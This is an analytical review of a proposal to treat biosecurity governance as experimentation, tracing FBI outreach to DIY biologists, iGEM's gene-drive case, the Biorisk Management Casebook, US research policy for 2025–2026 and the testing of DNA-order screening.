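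The bureau already had useful information about scientists' attitudes to law enforcement. It had worked on a survey with the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, which published the results in December 2008. *FAS Releases Survey Results on the Attitudes of Scientists Toward Law Enforcement* reports that 1,332 of the 10,969 scientists who received the survey completed it, or about 12%. Of these, 76% thought that law enforcement officers did not understand their work, and 71% thought that the agencies cared more about restricting research than about its scientific value. Only 15% had ever dealt with law enforcement professionally. Kavita Berger, who later co-wrote the *Science* article, helped to write up the survey (Federation of American Scientists, 2010).

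Evans and colleagues acknowledge this baseline but object that the FBI did not treat its cooperative approach as a hypothesis and choose measures to test it at the start. Later accounts mostly describe activity and reputation. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Edward You lists partners including the United Nations, Interpol and Europol. In his 2018 slides, Evans describes the unit as widely considered helpful, at least outside classified circles, but questions what would remain if key people left. The title of the Issues in Science and Technology interview, *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*, makes a claim that nobody could support without the missing measures. In that interview, Edward You compares a criminal investigation to defending a thesis: he states the suspected violation, works out what evidence he needs and prepares for objections. The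 FBI could have used the same method for its outreach.

The table sets out an experiment that the FBI might have run.

| Part of the experiment | Application to the FBI's outreach | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Pathogens already exist in nature and many sectors study them for good reasons, so governance should be as dispersed as the research | The article |
| Hypothesis | Where agents cooperate with laboratories, more scientists will recognise a worrying case and report it | Cooperation comes from the article; the prediction is an illustration |
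| Measures | Structured feedback from community laboratories on their dealings with the FBI | The article |
| Further measures | The share of scientists who would report a worrying fictional case, and the share who would wrongly report a harmless one | Illustration |
| Comparison | Field offices start the outreach in random order, and researchers compare areas that have it with areas still waiting | Illustration |
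| Result against the hypothesis | After two years, scientists in the early areas are no better at telling worrying cases from harmless ones | Illustration |

The test would be feasible with a few hundred scientists. If 30% of scientists would report the worrying case without the outreach and 45% with it, researchers would need about 160 scientists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more because scientists near the same field office are likely to resemble one another.

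The FBI would learn less from repeating the 2008 survey. With the same number of replies, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than a little over three percentage points. But if the outreach had reached one scientist in ten and won over half of the doubters among them, the 76% figure would have fallen by less than four points. With 88% of scientists not replying, a small shift in who answered could hide that change or produce a similar one. Scientists may also come to like the FBI more without getting better at noticing danger.

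The social scientists Tocchetti and Aguiton raise a deeper difficulty for the hypothesis in the title of their 2015 cultural analysis, *Is an FBI Agent a DIY Biologist Like Any Other?* An agent may join a discussion at a community laboratory as a friendly participant but still works for an agency that can investigate the other participants. Evans and colleagues cite the analysis only for the contrast between the outreach and the FBI's public image.

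O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the “New FBI”* illustrates the criticism with a three-day meeting between agents and DIY biologists in California in 2012. The agents presented themselves as the "new FBI", an intelligence organisation that gathers information and classifies it by forecast threats. The essay summarises the change as "the new FBI wants to get to know you". More contact between agents and laboratories could therefore mean more surveillance as well as more trust. A fair test would also record whether people stopped attending meetings or became more guarded about their work.

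The critics also question whether amateur biologists were a sensible target. *A Feral Science?* describes how the FBI saw them as a potential threat in the absence of the controls found in universities and industry. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) call it a "myth" that DIY biology could supply bioterrorists with knowledge and tools. If they are right, the outreach to community laboratories could pass every test in the table and still prevent very little. Evans and colleagues recommend working with social scientists to identify assumptions, but their article does not examine the assumption that amateur biologists are a sensible target.

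### Three lessons and a proposed review

Evans and colleagues offer three initial lessons. Organisations should frame their measures as hypotheses, identify and share difficult cases quickly, and connect with communities that have tried similar things. The FBI case is a good argument for the first, though officials who must defend a programme's budget may not want to say in advance what would count as failure.

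iGEM's record on sharing is mixed. It published its gene-drive policy within about four months and discussed the case at a workshop in 2017, but the detailed account in a journal came out more than five years after the event. A workshop reaches the people who attend it, while a regulator elsewhere would probably have had to wait for the paper.

To connect communities, the article recommends leadership programmes at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, meetings under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and a symposium run by ABSA. It gives no example of one organisation improving a rule because of another's results. iGEM came close in 2018, when a European team wanted to buy a genetic part from a Canadian supplier. The part came from a disease-causing bacterium that was not on the export-control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that harmonise such controls. But a close relative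 was on the list, and the part had the same function in both, so Canadian biosecurity officials were unsure whether the controls applied. The team found a supplier inside the European Union instead, and iGEM took the case to the Australia Group's chair and technical experts, so the people who wrote the list heard how it worked in practice. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* reports no change in the rules as a result.

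As an immediate step, Evans and colleagues ask governments, philanthropies and others to fund a review of existing governance experiments and how people carry them out. Practitioners could use the findings, and officials could build them into new policies. The review would cover industry, which does a large share of biological research, influences government decisions and has developed its own measures. For example, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which produce about 80% of the synthetic DNA used in research, screen orders and customers under a common protocol. The review would also look at parts of the world with little or no biosecurity governance, where setting up basic oversight is already hard.

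Such a review could quickly show whether people follow the rules and where they have difficulty. Showing what works would be harder, because programmes like the FBI's have no comparison group and few measures of success. Evans and colleagues do not suggest a budget, a lead organisation or a standard for judging the evidence. The review might be most useful in a country that is about to introduce oversight, because researchers could still take measurements beforehand.

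Evans and co-authors also want stronger shared resources for groups setting up new systems. Their examples are the Public Health Agency of Canada's guide to developing a national biosafety and biosecurity system and a biotechnology network run by a United Nations research institute. The manuscript also recommended a regional network in the Middle East and North Africa run by Gryphon Scientific, Berger's employer, but the published article omits that network. A guide gives newcomers a starting point, but they may repeat others' mistakes unless it records what failed elsewhere.

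### Obstacles to sharing

A public description of a gap in oversight is an information hazard because it may help someone exploit the gap. Other obstacles to sharing lessons have less to do with public safety. Governments classify information or restrict its export, companies protect commercial secrets and intellectual property, and institutions worry about their reputations. Communities also use different terms, and in the manuscript Evans and colleagues mention the cost of meeting in person. They think it particularly important to move useful lessons safely from classified facilities and companies to more open settings such as community laboratories.

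They reply that the processes of governance "may be less of a hazard to discuss" than specific gaps. This is reasonable for much of what they want to share. An organisation can explain how it trains reviewers, who makes decisions and how often it revises its rules without helping an attacker much.

The distinction does not hold when the subject is whether a process works. Anyone who reads that a committee checks only listed pathogens also learns that it does not check unlisted ones. The results of a governance experiment can reveal more, because detection rates for each type of project show which types are missed. Other organisations need these details to learn from the experiment, and general descriptions, though safer to publish, leave out most of the evidence.

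The gene-drive case suggests a better reply, which is to fix the gap before describing it. iGEM had a policy in place years before its staff published their full account of how the project got past the checks. This works less well when many institutions share the same weakness and some are slow to fix it. These institutions could report details to a trusted body that publishes only combined results, although outsiders would then find it harder to check the conclusions. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* suggests using encryption in DNA screening to let people search a database of dangerous sequences without seeing its contents.

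Reporting near misses can still damage an institution's reputation. A university that reports ten may look worse than one that reports none, even if it is better at finding them. Evans and colleagues encourage institutions to explore ways of discussing such matters but do not say why an institution would go first. iGEM had less to lose than most because it had no classified work, its teams already published what they did, and its near miss had harmed nobody.

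## Reception and later use of the idea

Most of the early coverage came from organisations connected with the article. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, ran a news story, and CSER, which had planned the workshop, posted a notice of that story. ABSA, whose president was a co-author, reprinted the summary by Evans and colleagues without comment.

Axios, an outside outlet, presented the article's argument narrowly, as a call for better oversight of laboratory work on dangerous viruses. Much of its story covered speculation that the coronavirus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, though it told readers that no hard evidence supported this. The story gave little sign that the article also dealt with export controls, FBI outreach and a student competition. Neither Axios nor the notices examined whether the proposal would work, so the coverage does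 not show that other specialists agreed with it. Later uses of the idea are more informative, although much of that work was by Evans and co-authors themselves.

### The Biorisk Management Casebook

Palmer and Evans led the project that came closest to the review proposed in 2020. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) describes how universities, funders, journals and other bodies handle the risks of life-science research in practice. The team listed 380 organisations from the literature and expert advice, cut the list to 52 that showed some evidence of managing these risks, and approached 33. Of these, 22 replied and nine completed case studies, of which the team published eight. The team also interviewed people at 12 more organisations without attributing particular practices to them.

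The shortlist included only organisations that already seemed to have relevant practices, so the casebook cannot show how common such practices are. Even organisations with established practices rarely document them formally. They are also reluctant to describe them, especially in public, though they value hearing what others do. One reviewer of the casebook called part of the problem "organizational imposter syndrome", meaning that staff feared their methods would look substandard, although the researchers thought them as good as anyone's. Some organisations became more guarded during the pandemic, probably because of the dispute over where the virus came from.

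The researchers first looked for measures against the deliberate misuse of research findings. They found very few formal examples, and people in other countries often did not know the term "dual use" or used it inconsistently. Most organisations had practices that mixed safety and security, so the team widened the project to cover both. A rule that assumes institutions have a separate process for misuse may therefore rely on a process that few of them have. Responsibility for checking research was also unclear. Some funders, journals and service providers leave it to research institutions, and iGEM later said this was how it missed the Minnesota gene drive.

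The casebook provides much weaker evidence about which practices work. Greene and colleagues call it "exceptionally difficult" to determine whether a practice is effective, and they relied on experts' opinions and organisations' own reports. One interviewee described a dramatic fall in laboratory accidents after protocols were tightened, but the interview was anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The researchers did not approach industry, which the proposed review was meant to cover, and 11 of the 20 participating organisations were American.

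The casebook is not an independent check on the article, because at least eight of the article's 18 authors took part as leaders, contributors or consulted experts. Four of the eight published case studies cover organisations where one of these authors had worked or served on a committee, and a fifth covers *Science* itself. A working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which later helped to fund the casebook, conceived the project in April 2019, three months before the Cambridge workshop, so the article did not inspire it.

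For now, Greene and colleagues recommend "making visible what is being tried, not just what seems best". This is a sensible start, but describing a practice does not test it. Their proposal to pilot a standard way of documenting each project's risk assessment could help. If 20 institutions recorded in the same format which projects they reviewed, why, and what they changed, researchers could compare them.

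### "Experimentation" in the WHO framework

In September 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework to help countries build their own systems for the responsible use of the life sciences. Greene and colleagues quote its statement that effective biorisk management "will require experimentation and regular revisiting of tools and mechanisms". The WHO also calls for ways to exchange information between the groups involved. These points closely resemble those in the 2020 article. The casebook team took part in the WHO's consultations on the framework, and the experts the team consulted included three WHO officials.

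Contact and a shared word do not prove influence. Cook, Liu and colleagues had already called governance an experiment in 2010, and "experimentation" is also an ordinary word for trying things out. In its statement, the WHO asks for tools to be revisited but does not mention hypotheses or measures chosen in advance, which distinguish the article's proposal from ordinary revision. A health ministry could follow the statement fully and still be unable to tell whether a new rule worked better than the old one.

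### Evans's seven requirements

Evans moved from Harvard to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an 11-member US body that included four sitting members of Congress. He led its work on biosecurity, biosafety, standards and responsible innovation, according to the GES Colloquium's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*. In April 2025 the commission unanimously recommended a consolidated federal capability to govern biotechnology. Evans then became a senior adviser at the Federation of American Scientists and developed the recommendation in a briefing paper, which the federation published in June 2026.

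The later paper describes American oversight as a "whoops then fix" cycle, in which something goes wrong, officials use the nearest available tool, and responsibility ends up wherever is most convenient. It also describes a "streetlight effect", in which each programme recognises only the problems that its existing tools can address. A scientist who isn't using a listed pathogen may conclude that the work raises no security concerns, and officials who run export controls have little reason to notice a danger that those controls can't address. Evans and his co-authors made much the same point about packages of assumptions in 2020, but the newer version is easier for an official to act on.

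The paper sets seven requirements for any new institution. Most of them develop something in the 2020 article.

| Requirement in 2026 | Nearest idea in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Identify a concern before choosing a tool, and keep the two steps independent | Each rule brings its own assumptions about what counts as a threat |
| Assess risks across several sectors, with no single sector in control | Lists miss unfamiliar dangers, and social scientists can help to find hidden assumptions |
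| Cover private as well as federal funding, from early research to deployment | The proposed review would include industry |
| Create new governing tools when existing ones are inadequate | Organisations are already trying new approaches |
| Test tools before full deployment | State a hypothesis and choose measures at the start |
| See each solution through to implementation | Study how people carry out rules in practice |
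| Revise oversight like software, with version control | iGEM revises its rules every year |

The requirement for testing goes furthest beyond the 2020 article, under which a rule could count as an experiment even if it applied everywhere from the first day. The 2026 paper calls for a trial first, with legal protection for participants and measurement of substantive outcomes. The trial could be an informal pilot or a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets selected organisations try something under supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. Participants need legal protection because a university might discover during the trial that it has been breaking a rule. A small trial also leaves other institutions as a comparison group, which federal rules usually do not.

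The paper gives no worked example, but such a trial could be simple. Before a new definition of dangerous research took effect, officials could ask committees at ten universities to apply it to the same 60 old proposals, which would create no new danger. The definition would probably be clear enough to enforce if the committees agreed on nearly all the proposals, but if they split on half, officials would know within weeks that the wording needed work.

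Software developers use version control to record each change to a program, so that they can trace a fault to the change that caused it and go back to an earlier version. The US government has repeatedly changed its oversight of risky research without keeping much of a comparable record. It issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, but Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that officials rarely evaluated the measures that followed the anthrax attacks and later controversial experiments. Oversight policies are also harder to revise than software, because a university needs months to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, while a developer can withdraw a bad update in an afternoon. Frequent revisions also leave less time to evaluate any one version.

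Little remains of the 2020 article's advice on sharing lessons. None of the seven requirements obliges an institution to share near misses or learn from organisations abroad. The 2026 paper mentions a no-fault system for reporting suspicious DNA orders, but only as something a better agency would already have prototyped. Other countries appear mainly as competitors, a sharp change from the 2020 article, whose authors included Dutch and Canadian officials.

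### One agency or many experimenters

One argument for consolidating oversight is that too many bodies now share it. Evans said in a 2026 talk that more than nine government agencies play a part in gene synthesis alone, according to the *Advisor*, a publication of CSPO, a policy consortium at Arizona State University. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when White House officials recognise a new problem, no single agency has the authority to solve it. Gillum, Evans's co-author in 2020, has also proposed a national agency for biosafety and biosecurity. A central body could require institutions to report results in a common form, which might overcome the reluctance described in the casebook. If Congress gave it new powers, it could also oversee privately funded research.

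The 2020 argument suggests that if one body chooses the assumptions, a mistaken one might reach every laboratory at once, with fewer institutions doing things differently enough to expose it. A body that designs its own tools and also judges whether they work has an incentive to judge them favorably. Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the challenges for DNA-screening policy. The seven requirements are meant to prevent one sector from controlling which concerns the institution identifies, but they do not include an outside evaluator.

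There is little evidence that an agency would do better. The briefing paper cites long delays, including 13 years to update guidance on gene-synthesis screening and ten to modernise DURC oversight. These delays show that the present system is slow, but the claim that a well-designed agency would have introduced screening within 18 months is a guess. The commission's unanimous recommendation is weaker support than it looks, because Evans led the commission's work on the subject before citing its conclusion.

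The proposed agency is an untested governing tool, so by the paper's standard someone should try it on a small scale first. Oversight of gene synthesis would be an obvious candidate. One office could take it over for a few years, with targets set beforehand, before Congress transferred any other responsibilities. A more modest body that only set common measures and collected results would have less authority but leave universities and companies free to try different methods.

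### What US research policy now requires

The single policy of May 2024 lasted barely two years. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for its replacement and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued to begin carrying out the order, including one in June 2025 on ending or suspending such projects.

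The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and that could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body must review work that could have such an outcome. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, though the White House will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

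The government describes the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach" to a "risk-based approach". This moves away from an assumption that Evans and his co-authors had criticised. However, like the Stanford proposal of 2022, it relies more on scientists' ability to judge their own work. Lead scientists must make a written declaration for every federal life-sciences proposal. Their institutions and funders check it, and anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

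In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are broad and that shutting down such research would hamper the response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would instead invest in safer facilities and training. The government says the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Officials could have tested both claims by applying the new definitions to a few hundred past grants and counting the vaccine and surveillance projects they covered.

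The policy requires reporting and review, but not evidence that it reduces risk. Funding agencies must send the White House annual reports with any recommended changes to the process. The independent body must report publicly on its recommendations each year, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy must review the policy at least every four years. No provision requires a pilot, a baseline or a measure of how many dangerous projects the system catches. The document also gives no figures on how earlier policies performed.

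Its most useful provision for learning is optional. The independent body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. Suppose scientists file 10,000 such declarations in a year and an audit of 2,500 finds five mistakes. That would suggest about 20 mistakes in all, within a factor of about two, and repeated audits would show whether training was helping. But penalties could distort the figures, because they give scientists who realise late that a project raises concern a reason to keep quiet. They may also lead cautious institutions to refer so many harmless projects that reviewers cannot keep up.

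It is too early to know the results. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. Potentially dangerous work remains suspended until the guidance and the new review system are in place. NIH is also replacing its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date back nearly 50 years. *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. Before writing the draft, NIH held six regional listening sessions, which may have revealed problems with the old rules but could not test the draft's proposals.

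The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would go a little further. According to Evans, Lim and Jeffery, the bill would give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight, including its effectiveness, and the findings would inform reforms that might consolidate agencies. The bill apparently requires one assessment rather than ongoing evaluation. Even Evans, Lim and Jeffery call the deadline ambitious. Attacks are too rare for officials to learn much from them in 90 days, though they could collect existing records and send mock proposals to review committees.

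The bill competes with many other proposals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a 15-page appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to pass a law on DNA screening, one of the bill's subjects. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

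### Testing the screening of DNA orders

DNA screening suits the experimental approach better than most areas of biosecurity, because testers can place mock orders and count how many get through. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026 (described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also "red-team" the suppliers and screening systems, posing as an attacker to look for weaknesses.

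This tests actual performance, and the phased start gives officials time to use early results. But NIST's work depends on funding, the policy does not cover buyers who receive no federal money, and a review is required only every four years. NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers and to require a review of the rules every two years and tests that include AI-designed sequences.

The funder Sentinel Bio has gone further in defining success. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. These targets can be tested, as a good hypothesis must be, because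 it would be clear if the field missed them.

Another of the targets Monrad and colleagues set is for policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. A public table of each company's score would remove that uncertainty, so here too testers may have to publish only combined results.
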